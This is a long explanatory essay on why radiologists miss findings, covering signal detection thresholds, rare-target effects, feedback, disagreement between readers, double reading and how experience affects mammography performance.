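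When the two bell curves of signal detection theory are equally wide, the threshold c equals ln(β)/d′, where β is the required likelihood ratio. The table shows the results for a hypothetical reader with a d′ of 2.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false positives | Required likelihood ratio | Threshold c | Diseased cases missed | False positives among healthy cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
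| 1% | 1 | 99 | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 20 | 4.95 | 0.80 | 42% | 4% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |

If a miss and a false positive are equally bad and prevalence is 1%, the ideal reader misses 90% of cases. Few patients would accept this, since a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary follow-up test. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, the greater harm exactly offsets the rarity of the disease, and the reader should use the same threshold as in the first row. Whether radiologists are too strict therefore depends on how many false positives are worth accepting to find one more cancer, which isn't a question about perception.

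### Whether only the threshold changes

In the Boston experiment, the radiologists found 88% of the cancers in the laboratory and had a false positive rate of 27%, so d′ was about 1.8 and c was −0.28. In the clinic, they found 70% and had a false positive rate of 20%, so d′ was about 1.4 and c was 0.16. By these rough estimates, their threshold was stricter in the clinic, and they also seem to have been worse at telling cancer from normal tissue.

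If d′ had stayed at 1.8, a threshold strict enough to reduce false positives to 20% would have raised misses only from 12% to 17%. The other 13 percentage points would have to come from poorer discrimination or chance. Discrimination may be poorer because readers stop searching early, and so get no evidence from tumours they never look at, or because they are distracted in the clinic.

These calculations use pooled data, so they can't settle the matter. No single radiologist read enough cases in the clinic to have a meaningful d′. Pooling strict and lenient readers also makes d′ look smaller than it is for any of them. The two invented readers in the first section both had a d′ of 2.12, but their averaged rates give about 2.0. Pooling affects both settings, though perhaps the clinic more, since it had more readers. Chance matters more than pooling, because with only 50 cancers and 50 normal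 cases, the clinic's d′ has a margin of error of about ±0.5, wide enough to include the laboratory's.

The likelihood ratio at which the radiologists reported cancer only doubled, from about 0.6 in the laboratory to 1.2 in the clinic. Under the formula, it should have risen 99-fold if a missed cancer were equally bad, relative to a false positive, in both settings. By this estimate, the radiologists behaved as if a missed cancer were about 80 times as bad as a false positive in the clinic, but less than twice as bad in the laboratory, where nobody's health was at stake.

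Gur and colleagues seemed to find no prevalence effect in an earlier experiment. In 2003 they had radiologists read the same kinds of cases at different prevalences in a laboratory, and the area under the ROC curve didn't change. They planned to vary prevalence from about 33% to about 2%, according to the grant summary on Grantome.

But the area under the curve can stay the same while a reader moves to a stricter threshold and misses more disease. When Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence. Evans and colleagues consider this consistent with a shift in threshold. Both experiments are therefore evidence that the threshold can move. Their results on whether discrimination gets worse may conflict, but the drop in Boston is too uncertain to establish that.

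A larger body of evidence supports Gur on discrimination. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, most of them laboratory experiments in which the rare targets appeared on 2–5% of trials. Thresholds were stricter at low prevalence by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. The average difference in discrimination (d′) was only 0.13 standard deviations, and its confidence interval included zero.

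The size of the threshold shift is less certain than its direction. Small studies tended to report bigger shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results, but Caruso and colleagues think differences between the tasks are a likelier explanation. They had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. An average change of zero in d′ also doesn't rule out a drop in a particular setting, such as a busy screening clinic.

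### How readers learn that a target is rare

Feedback makes the threshold shift larger. Caruso and colleagues found that thresholds moved almost one standard deviation further in experiments that gave feedback after every trial. A likely reason is that the balance of errors changes as disease becomes rarer. Suppose a reader misclassifies 16% of diseased cases and 16% of healthy ones. Among 100 cases, the reader would make eight misses and eight false positives at 50% prevalence, but about three misses and 13 false positives at 20% prevalence. Someone who learns of each error will try to reduce the false positives by becoming stricter about calling a case diseased.

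Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested this in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* with 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, and 25 novices. Blast cells are abnormal white blood cells that often indicate leukaemia. Participants classified photographs of single cells. Half of the cells were blasts at first, and the share then fell to 20% without announcement.

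With feedback after each cell, both groups became stricter about calling a cell a blast when blasts became rarer, but the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed reliably. Feedback didn't improve d′ in either group. Professionals who reviewed more than 1,000 blood smears a year shifted their thresholds, as did those who reviewed fewer than 500, though each of these subgroups had only nine people.

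Breast radiologists rarely get immediate feedback, but they know that cancer is rare. Lyu and colleagues suggest that this knowledge is enough to produce a strict threshold. In their experiment, the professionals who started without feedback were stricter than neutral from the start (c = 0.37), whereas the novices were not. The professionals may have brought the habit from work, although the researchers didn't know how common blasts were in the samples they saw there.

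A strict threshold can also outlast the conditions that caused it. After a block with feedback that ended with rare blasts, people stayed strict in the next block even though half of the cells were blasts again. They no longer got feedback, so they had no clear sign that anything had changed. A radiologist who moves from a screening clinic to a cancer hospital might have the same problem, but the experiment didn't test radiologists.

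People who don't know how common targets are and get no feedback sometimes become more willing to report a target as targets get rarer. In a 2018 experiment by Levari and colleagues, people judged whether dots were blue or purple, and they called more of the ambiguous dots blue when blue dots became rare. The effect is much less consistent for images with a clearer right answer, and it didn't appear reliably for blood cells.

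### Rare signs of a common disease

Even when a disease is fairly common, some of its signs may be very rare. Mitroff and Biggs point out in *The ultra-rare-item effect* that cancer appears in about 0.5% of mammograms, but that one of its signs, a distortion in the breast tissue's structure, appears in fewer than 0.05%.

*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from millions of searches in a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that appeared in less than 0.15%. The common and rare items were different objects, and players had less practice at recognising the rarest ones, so a stricter threshold may not explain the whole gap.

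Rarity may increase misses most for targets that take longer to recognise. In an experiment that Wolfe and colleagues describe in *Normal blindness*, people searched both for particular objects, such as one specific shoe, and for anything in a category, such as any fruit. When the particular objects were much more common, people missed the category targets at seven times the rate. Wolfe and colleagues think people had learned to spend only as long on each object as the common targets required. They may have looked at a lemon and moved on before recognising it as a fruit. If radiologists do the same, a disease that is rare and looks different in each patient would be especially easy to miss.

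### Bursts of common targets

In experiments published in 2007, Wolfe's group tried seven ways of reducing the prevalence effect, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven helped people find more of the rare targets. The researchers interrupted long blocks, in which targets were rare and people got no feedback, with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback on every trial. After these bursts, people also gave more false positives.

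This is what we would expect if bursts change the threshold. Caruso and colleagues explain that people learn how common targets are mainly from the trials with feedback. If targets are common in those trials, people keep expecting them when they become rare again. Bursts therefore work by making people overestimate how common targets are, and don't necessarily make them better at recognising a tumour.

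The Boston figures allow a rough estimate of how many false positives a burst would add for each extra cancer found. If a burst relaxed radiologists' thresholds enough to raise the false positive rate from 20% to 27%, while d′ stayed at the clinic's 1.4, they would find about 77% of cancers instead of 70%. Among 1,000 women, three of whom had cancer, this would mean about 70 more false positives and 0.2 more cancers found, or over 300 false positives for each additional cancer. If radiologists also regained the d′ they had in the laboratory, there would be about 130 for each additional cancer. The test cases were unusually difficult, so the ratio in ordinary screening could be quite different.

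*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports some evidence that bursts help newly trained airport screeners, but by 2016 Wolfe's group had not had the chance to try them in radiology. Nobody else seems to have published such a trial. In July 2026, Caruso and colleagues still cited only the 2007 experiments and the one with airport screeners as evidence for bursts.

The closest test with radiologists found no benefit. AuntMinnieEurope's *Priming doesn't work for mammograms, study finds* describes a 2014 study by Lewis and colleagues in which eight radiologists read two sets of 40 mammograms. One set contained four cancers, and the other contained six, including two easy ones placed three and five cases before a subtle one. The area under the ROC curve was 0.884 without the easy cancers and 0.845 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another 16 radiologists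 read a set in which an easy cancer came immediately before each subtle one, and their performance didn't change significantly between the first and second halves.

This wasn't a real test of bursts, because it added only two cancers and the news report doesn't mention any feedback. Even without the easy cancers, 10% of the cases had cancer, far more than in a screening clinic, so there may have been little prevalence effect to remove. Hospitals could instead mix test cancers into ordinary work, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found this was no more sensitive than having two people screen each case.

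Other laboratory remedies also change people's expectations or the consequences of their errors. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), Caruso and colleagues report that feedback exaggerating people's misses made them too ready to call mammograms abnormal, reversing the usual shift. This method would be hard to use in a hospital because it requires deceiving radiologists about their errors. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), rewards for finding rare targets reduced the low prevalence effect, as the formula would predict, since missing a target then meant losing a reward.

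A second reader may be more practical, despite the disappointing result for pairs in 2007. Kunar describes a later experiment in which two people searching the same mammogram missed fewer cancers. Pairs who worked in the same room became better at telling cancer from normal tissue. When the two worked separately, the improvement came from a less strict threshold. But a second reader doubles the number of radiologists needed, which is one reason hospitals have turned to computer prompts.

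## Disagreement between radiologists and within one radiologist

A second reader is only useful if they sometimes report what the first one missed, and radiologists who read the same scan often differ. Interobserver agreement is how often two readers give the same answer. Intraobserver agreement is how often one reader gives the same answer twice, usually months apart so that they have forgotten the scan. Both are easier to measure than sensitivity because they need no reference standard, but without one they can't show whether the answer was right.

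### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of scans on which two readers agree can look impressive when most scans are normal. Suppose two radiologists read the same 1,000 scans and each flags 50 (5%) as suspicious.

| | Reader B flags | Reader B doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A flags | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Reader A doesn't flag | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The two radiologists agree on 940 of the 1,000 scans, or 94%. But of the 80 scans that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 20. The rest of their agreement is on the 920 scans that neither found suspicious.

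Cohen's kappa (κ), named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for the agreement that readers would reach by chance. Two readers who each flagged 5% of scans at random would both flag 0.25% of them and both pass 90.25%, so they would agree on 90.5%. Kappa compares the readers' improvement on chance with the largest improvement possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

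Here kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. Kappa is 1 when readers agree on everything and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. If the answers form a scale, from "normal" to "suspicious for cancer", researchers often use a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for close answers.

Kappa depends on the prevalence of the disease as well as on the readers. Suppose two readers each have a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and make their errors independently. Their kappa is 0.49 if half of the patients have the disease, but 0.05 if 1% do. At 1%, most of the scans they flag are false positives, and they seldom flag the same healthy patient. A kappa from a test set full of cancers is therefore a poor guide to agreement in a screening clinic.

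### Radiologists reading the same mammograms

In an American study, Elmore, Wells and colleagues (1994) had ten radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, 27 of whom had cancer. Howard (1994) reports in *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management*, a thesis from the same project, that one radiologist called 16% of the mammograms normal and another called 61% normal. Sensitivity ranged from 37% to 85% across the ten radiologists, and the more sensitive readers often recommended immediate tests for many women who didn't have cancer. The median weighted kappa between pairs of readers was 0.47.

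For 25% of the women, one radiologist recommended a biopsy while another recommended only routine follow-up. This figure would have been lower with fewer radiologists, because ten radiologists make 45 pairs and a woman is counted if any one pair conflicts. Elmore and colleagues make the same point and consider comparisons between pairs a more conservative estimate of disagreement.

In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (Molins, Macià and colleagues, 2008), 28 radiologists in Spain read the same 200 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer. Sensitivity ranged from 63% to 97% and specificity from 34% to 85%. The set was harder to read than ordinary screening mammograms. About 60 of the 170 healthy women were included because the screening programme had recalled them for further tests, and the radiologists had no earlier mammograms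 for comparison.

Chance could account for much of the range in sensitivity. With only 30 cancers, each miss lowers a radiologist's sensitivity by more than 3 percentage points. If the 28 radiologists had been equally good and had missed cancers at random, the best and worst could still have differed by about 27 points, compared with the 34 observed. The same calculation for specificity gives about 15 points, but the observed range was 51. The radiologists therefore clearly differed in how readily they recalled healthy women, but the evidence that they differed in how well they found cancers is weaker.

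Radiologists also differ in ordinary practice. According to AHRQ's *Community radiologists vary widely in how they interpret the same screening mammograms*, a later study by Elmore's group examined 8,734 screening mammograms read by 24 community radiologists. The younger, more recently trained radiologists had two to four times as many false positives as the older ones.

Other tasks produce less variation. Yee's *Just how much reader variability is there in abdominal CT?* describes a Mayo Clinic study of cancers that had spread to the liver. Specialists in abdominal imaging were more accurate overall than trainees and other radiologists, but the researchers found no evidence that the groups differed in sensitivity.

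The rate of disagreement also depends on how serious a difference must be to count. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (2026) compares residents' reports on 993 urgent CT and MRI scans with consultants' opinions. The consultants disagreed with something in 14.5% of the reports, disagreed in a way that would change the patient's treatment in 5.6%, and rated the discrepancy as major in 1.8%.

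### Threshold, skill and momentary noise

Two radiologists can disagree because one needs less evidence to report a finding, because one is better at telling disease from healthy tissue, or because their judgement varies from one reading to the next. The same radiologist might scroll past a nodule on one reading and notice it on another, or judge a borderline case differently the second time. The ten American radiologists met afterwards to discuss their disagreements and attributed most of them to differences in what they had seen, how they characterised it and how worried they were about it.

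The Spanish results depended heavily on the threshold for recall. Molins and colleagues counted a woman as recalled even if the radiologist put her mammogram in a category that usually means "probably benign". This gave an average sensitivity of 84% and a false-positive rate of 36%. Counting that category as negative would have lowered these figures to 74% and 16% for the same readings. Two radiologists who agree that a shadow is probably harmless can therefore get very different scores if only one of them would recall the woman.

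In *Variability in the interpretation of screening mammograms by US radiologists*, Beam, Layde and Sullivan (1996) gave 79 mammograms to 108 radiologists from 50 randomly chosen American centres and used ROC curves to separate the radiologists' skill from the thresholds they set. Sensitivity varied by at least 40 percentage points, and the share of healthy women whom radiologists would have sent for a biopsy varied by at least 45 points. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold, varied by at most 11%.

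Much of the variation was therefore in thresholds, but an 11% difference in area under the ROC curve isn't small. Suppose one reader has an area of 0.85 and another 0.74. If both wrongly flag 10% of healthy women, the standard bell-curve model predicts that the better reader will find 57% of cancers and the other 36%.

Skill also seems to vary among radiologists who read mammograms of women with a lump or another symptom. OBG Management (2008) summarises a study in which 123 radiologists read 35,895 of these mammograms, with sensitivity ranging from 27% to 100%. Sensitivity varied substantially even among radiologists with similar false-positive rates, so different thresholds alone can't explain the variation. But the radiologists read an average of only 292 mammograms each, and most of the women presumably didn't have cancer, so chance must have produced some of the extreme values.

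Researchers have to show the same person the same scan twice to measure momentary noise. In a 2010 study by Abujudeh and colleagues, experienced radiologists reread abdominal CTs. Their new readings differed from a colleague's in 26% of cases and from their own earlier ones in up to 32%. If radiologists differ from themselves about as often as from each other, lasting differences in skill or threshold can't explain much of their disagreement. But an abdominal CT report covers many organs, so radiologists have more chances to differ than they would on a yes-or-no question.

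Mammogram readers appear more consistent with themselves than with each other. The ten American radiologists reread their 150 mammograms after five months and agreed more with their own earlier readings than with their colleagues'. In a study by Berg, Campassi and colleagues, readers agreed with one another on how to manage 55% of 86 breast lesions, and individual readers repeated their own decision in 85% of the cases they reread. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because it is harder for a whole group to agree than for one person to give the same answer twice.

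Repeated readings can also show whether people miss the same targets each time. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) asked volunteers to find a letter T among Ls and showed them each display twice. If misses are random, the share of targets missed both times should equal the product of the two miss rates. If people always miss the same targets, it should equal the smaller rate.

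The misses were almost entirely random when the letters were white on plain grey. When the letters varied in contrast and the background resembled the texture of a mammogram, the volunteers missed some targets repeatedly, especially the faint ones. Neither a dot that jumped around the display to spread their attention nor a square that moved over the display systematically helped. Drawing a box around every letter reduced the repeated misses, but software can only do this if it knows where the letters are. The volunteers weren't radiologists, but the result suggests that a second look should help more with conspicuous findings than with faint ones.

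### Why radiologists who diagnose more can also miss more

Radiologists are usually hard to compare in ordinary practice because they see different patients. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) addresses this problem with data from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration, where an X-ray generally goes to whoever is on call. Radiologists working at the same hospital at similar times therefore get a similar mix of patients. The study covers 4.7 million chest X-rays and 3,199 radiologists.

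For each radiologist, the researchers calculated the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia. They also calculated a miss rate, which is the share of all patients, not just those with pneumonia, who left without a diagnosis but received one within the next ten days. The diagnosis rate was 8.9% at the 10th percentile of radiologists and 12.3% at the 90th, and the miss rate was 0.2% at the 10th percentile and 1.8% at the 90th.

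Suppose all radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in their thresholds for diagnosing pneumonia. A radiologist with a lower threshold would diagnose more patients. Each additional diagnosis would prevent a miss if the patient had pneumonia and leave the number of misses unchanged if not. If the diagnosis rate rose by one percentage point, the miss rate would therefore stay the same or fall by up to one point.

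Patients whose X-rays went to a radiologist with a high diagnosis rate were in fact more likely to go home with undiagnosed pneumonia. The radiologists must therefore have differed in skill, and those who diagnosed more must have been less skilled on average. Anyone who assumed equal skill would have concluded that diagnosing patients with pneumonia, and so giving them antibiotics, makes them more likely to come back with it.

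Differences in how sick the radiologists' patients were don't seem to explain the link between diagnoses and misses. Chan and colleagues found small differences across all 104 hospital groups, but almost none in 44 groups where patients' ages were evenly spread among radiologists. The link was even stronger in those 44. It also remained under all 1,024 combinations of adjustments for patients' characteristics.

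The link arises because untreated pneumonia can kill a patient, whereas unnecessary antibiotics usually do less harm. Chan and colleagues estimate that, on average, radiologists treat a miss as 6.7 times as bad as a false positive. A radiologist who can't tell clearly who has pneumonia will therefore do better to diagnose more of the doubtful cases.

They measure skill as the correlation between a radiologist's impression of the X-ray and the patient's true condition. The correlation was 0.93 for a radiologist at the 90th percentile and 0.76 for one at the 10th. The table applies their formula to 1,000 patients, 51 of whom have pneumonia (their estimate of the prevalence). The last column shows what would happen if a hospital made the less skilled radiologist diagnose pneumonia in as few patients as the more skilled one.

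| | More skilled radiologist | Less skilled radiologist | Less skilled radiologist, with diagnoses limited to 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed | 95 | 118 | 95 |
| Pneumonias missed | 5 | 15 | 19 |
| False positives | 49 | 82 | 63 |

The less skilled radiologist diagnoses more patients but misses three times as many pneumonias. The limit would make the two radiologists' diagnosis rates similar, but under the model's weights, the additional misses would do more harm than the avoided false positives would have done. A hospital that looked only at diagnosis rates might think it had solved the problem.

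According to the model, differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in how often radiologists diagnosed pneumonia and 78% of the variation in how often they missed it. These percentages depend on more assumptions than the basic finding does. Once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia, so the researchers inferred the false positives from bell curves like those of signal detection theory. Radiologists also made the diagnosis jointly with the doctor who ordered the X-ray.

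"Skill" in this study includes momentary noise in a radiologist's judgement. A radiologist whose judgement varies from day to day has a less accurate impression of each X-ray, and in the data this looks the same as a lasting inability to recognise pneumonia. Even two equally skilled radiologists with the same threshold will disagree about some patients, because they make random errors on different X-rays.

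### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Two radiologists who called every screening mammogram normal would agree perfectly but find no cancers, so agreement doesn't show that radiologists are accurate. Disagreement is more informative, because when two radiologists give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 20% of scans, their error rates must average at least 10%. The average could be much higher, since they may both be wrong on scans where they agree.

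Such disagreement is a problem for studies that use an expert panel as the reference standard. In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues, 2023), two specialists reread 1,006 X-rays of injured patients without seeing the original reports. By the specialists' consensus, the original readers had missed 67 findings and reported 32 that weren't there. The researchers acknowledge that the specialists' own mistakes may have affected these numbers.

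The panel's mistakes could substantially distort the readers' measured accuracy. About 41% of the X-rays were abnormal. Suppose the panel missed 5% of the abnormal ones and saw an abnormality on 2% of the normal ones. In 1,000 X-rays, a reader who made no mistakes would then appear to have missed about 12 abnormalities and given about 20 false positives. But if the readers and the panel tend to make the same mistakes, the readers look better than they are, because missing a fracture that the panel also missed counts as a correct reading.

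Panel errors distort measured sensitivity much more when a disease is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and a panel identifies all of them but also wrongly labels 1% of the healthy patients as diseased. The panel's list would have 199 names, 99 of them wrong. A perfect reader would report only the 100 real cases, so their sensitivity measured against the panel would be about 50%.

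A larger panel can average out its members' random errors, but not the errors they share. Discussion may introduce more shared errors if members defer to each other. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, mention this risk as a reason to combine independent votes instead.

### What a second reader adds

In much of Europe, two radiologists read each screening mammogram independently and discuss the ones on which they disagree. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads it alone. The benefit of a second reader depends on how often both miss the same cancers. If each misses a share p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

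p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose each reader misses 30% of findings. If their misses are independent (ρ = 0), both will miss 9% of findings. If the correlation is 0.5, both will miss 19.5%, so the second reader catches only about a third of what the first reader misses.

A correlation of 0.5 would arise, for example, if neither reader could recognise about 18% of the cancers and each randomly missed 15% of the rest. Adding a third reader with the same limits would reduce the share missed by everyone only from 19.5% to about 18%, and adding more such readers would leave it at about 18%.

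Real misses can be even more strongly correlated. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (2009) reports on eight radiologists in 28 pairs. Average sensitivity was 63.9% for a single reader and 68.6% for double reading. If the misses had been independent, double reading would have raised sensitivity to about 87%. The actual figures imply a correlation of about 0.8. Cancers that weren't visible on the mammogram probably account for part of this correlation.

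Two of the eight radiologists specialised in breast imaging, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader detected. Double reading also led to 148 more referrals, with about three false alarms for each additional cancer.

Second reading led to more false positives per additional cancer in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018), a study of 99,013 mammograms in which neither reader knew the other's opinion. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. The second reader therefore increased the number of cancers found by 13%, with 6.5 false positives for each additional cancer.

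Double reading works partly by lowering the threshold for recall when a hospital recalls every woman whose mammogram either reader finds suspicious. In *Effect of human variability on independent double reading in screening mammography*, Beam, Sullivan and Layde (1996) formed 131 pairs of radiologists and calculated what each radiologist would gain from a partner. On average, the true-positive rate rose by 8–14% and the false-positive rate by 4–10%. Some radiologists gained many true positives and few false ones, while others did the reverse. Having a more experienced partner didn't necessarily help.

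Second readings also change reports outside breast screening. AuntMinnieEurope's *Can double reading ever be viable in daily practice?* describes a 2016 study of 1,071 abdominal CTs that two consultant radiologists had read. Surgeons judged that 14% of the reports changed in clinically important ways after the second reading, though a change isn't always an improvement. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (2018) found that second opinions from specialists in brain imaging had a benefit in two studies and none in two others.

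### Pooling several readers

Larger groups of radiologists can reduce misses and false positives at the same time. Wolf and colleagues used existing readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists and randomly drew groups of up to 15. Under one rule, a group recalled a patient if a majority of its members wanted to. Under another, it did so if the share who wanted to was above a different cutoff (a quorum). The researchers chose the quorum using half of the mammograms and tested it on the other half.

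| | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, on average | 76% | 34% |
| Five radiologists, quorum set to find more cancers | 86% | about 34% |
| Five radiologists, quorum set to reduce false positives | about 76% | 23% |

Groups did better than their best member. Pooling works because colleagues usually outvote one radiologist's random error, and because radiologists are good at different kinds of case. The improvement would be larger if their errors were independent. A simple majority of five would then have a sensitivity of 91% and a false-positive rate of 21%, both better than those of either real group in the table. The benefit of adding more radiologists levelled off at around nine.

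In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (2018), majority votes also improved readings of the lower spine on X-rays and MRI. For one way of classifying the MRI results, groups of three had significantly better sensitivity than their average member, but not better specificity.

Few hospitals could afford to have five radiologists read every mammogram. Wolf and colleagues suggest having two radiologists read each one and consulting a larger group only when they disagree. This would save time, but the group would never see cancers that both readers missed. In the study of 28 pairs, such cancers made up about 31% of the total.

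## What feedback radiologists get and what they learn from it

When both readers miss a cancer at screening, neither can learn of it until the woman finds a lump or comes back for her next mammogram, which may be two or three years later. By then she may be at another hospital, under a doctor who has no reason to contact the original readers. After a false positive, further tests usually show within weeks that nothing is wrong.

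### How many misses a radiologist hears about

Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year and 5 of every 1,000 women have cancer, for a total of 25 cancers. If the radiologist misses 20% of them, he or she has five misses a year to learn from. If the radiologist also recalls 5% of the healthy women, he or she has about 250 false positives a year, or 50 for every miss.

A radiologist can learn from the five misses only if someone finds the old mammogram, sees that the cancer was visible and shows it to them. Double reading reveals some misses sooner. In the largest double-reading study described earlier, second readers increased the number of cancers found by 13%. At that rate, a first reader who finds 20 cancers a year would soon hear from a colleague about two or three more. The other misses are discovered late, as are all five where only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

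A radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year would, on average, get one with a finding present in 1 scan in 100,000 every 20 years. More than one radiologist in five would never get such a scan in a 30-year career, and those who did might miss the finding and never learn of the error.

Feedback on chest X-rays can be just as sparse. In the university department where peer review counted misses on 0.05% of chest X-rays, a radiologist who read 5,000 a year would have learned of two or three misses, months after making them. If their actual miss rate was 1%, they missed something on 50 X-rays and learned of about one in 20 of those misses.

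Radiologists don't always learn even about their false positives, because a colleague may do the follow-up imaging. *Effect of Radiologists' Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance* (Buist, Anderson and Smith, 2014) examined the records of 96 American radiologists and found that 38% followed up 25 or fewer of their own recalls a year.

Residents get far more correction than qualified radiologists, most of whose readings are not routinely checked. Consultants check residents' reports, but a resident learns from this only what the consultant thinks, and so can pick up the consultant's habitual mistakes.

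### When intuition can be trusted

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to expert judgement from opposite directions. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they settled on two conditions that must hold before an expert's intuition deserves trust:

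- The environment has to offer valid cues, meaning stable links between what the expert can observe and what is true or will happen.
- The expert has to have had a chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because a stock's price already reflects any public information that would predict it.

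Kahneman and Klein also draw on the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who distinguished kind learning environments from wicked ones. Feedback in a kind environment is prompt and accurate, so people correct their mistakes with practice. In a wicked one, misleading feedback can make people more confident in a wrong intuition. Hogarth's example is an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

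Radiology mostly meets the first condition, since tumours and fractures look different from healthy tissue, though sometimes only slightly. Whether it meets the second depends on the task. A radiologist who sends a woman for a biopsy usually gets a clear answer from a pathologist within days or weeks, which is about as good as feedback gets in medicine. At the Stockholm hospital where a second radiologist rereads every emergency head CT, the first reader could learn of a missed bleed within days, but only if the second reader saw it.

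Calling a screening mammogram normal is much closer to the wicked end, where feedback is late, missing or misleading. A radiologist who called all 5,000 mammograms normal would be right 99.5% of the time, and would learn of the 25 missed cancers late or never. Because radiologists hear nothing after a correct "normal" and can hear nothing for a long time after a missed cancer, thousands of their readings seem to be confirmed, including some that were wrong. Diagnosing pneumonia has a similar problem, because a patient's recovery on antibiotics seems to confirm the diagnosis even if it was wrong.

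Radiologists also get feedback from the cancers they find, because a biopsy confirms that what they saw was cancer. But this sample is biased towards cancers they already knew how to recognise, and it leaves out the cancers they missed, from which they would learn the most.

Kahneman and Klein call uneven skill of this kind "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal in most professions. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than hail. A radiologist could be very good at judging whether a visible mass needs a biopsy and much worse at knowing which normal-looking scans need a second look. Kahneman and Klein warn that people can't reliably tell which of their own intuitions are skilled, since they can feel just as confident in the unskilled ones.

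### Years of practice and number of scans

If radiologists learn mainly from the errors they hear about, experience should reduce their false positives more than their misses. The evidence on mammography partly fits this prediction.

In an analysis of 1.6 million screening mammograms read by 231 American radiologists, those without specialist training in breast imaging improved fastest in their first three years of practice. Their odds of a false positive fell by 11–15% a year, with no detectable change in sensitivity. Radiologists in their first year recalled 33 women for each cancer they found, compared with 24 for those with three years' experience and 19 for those with 20 years'. Radiologists who had done a fellowship in breast imaging showed no learning curve, because they already met the desired standards in their first year.

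These radiologists got better at avoiding the error that their patients' follow-up tests revealed. But misses may have stayed the same for other reasons. Cancers are rare, so a modest change in sensitivity is hard to detect, and some poor readers may have stopped reading mammograms.

The Spanish test of 28 radiologists, reported by Molins and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Of the 28, 21 read mammograms routinely and seven didn't. The two groups found almost the same share of cancers (85% and 84%), but the routine readers correctly identified a larger share of the women without cancer (66%, compared with 56%).

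The United States requires radiologists who read mammograms to read 960 every two years, while England requires 5,000 a year. Buist's *US and International Variation in Volume and Performance Measures* summarises a study of 120 American radiologists in which those who read the fewest mammograms had the most false positives. Sensitivity averaged 85% and didn't differ significantly with the number read. Volume explained little of the variation between radiologists. Buist estimates that raising the American minimum to 1,000 screening mammograms a year would save $35.6 million in unnecessary follow-up tests, about 2% of what the country spends on them.

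Reading too many mammograms a year may make radiologists less accurate. A Norwegian team led by Hoff studied 121 radiologists and 2.3 million screening examinations from 2006 to 2016, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Is there a sweet spot for mammography volume*. Radiologists who read between 4,000 and 10,000 examinations a year performed best, and sensitivity tended to fall above 10,000. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists' preferences* suggests that fatigue and time pressure may be responsible. Under the assumptions above, a radiologist who reads 10,000 examinations a year has only about ten misses a year to learn from, though that is twice as many as one who reads 5,000.

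Some apparent effects of experience are differences in the threshold for calling a mammogram abnormal. In an earlier American study, radiologists who read more mammograms found a larger share of the cancers but also gave more false positives. Those with more years of practice gave fewer false positives but found a smaller share of the cancers, which conflicts with the finding that sensitivity holds steady. After adjustment for factors that affect the threshold, accuracy was not related to years of practice (P = .34) or to the number of mammograms read (P = .94).

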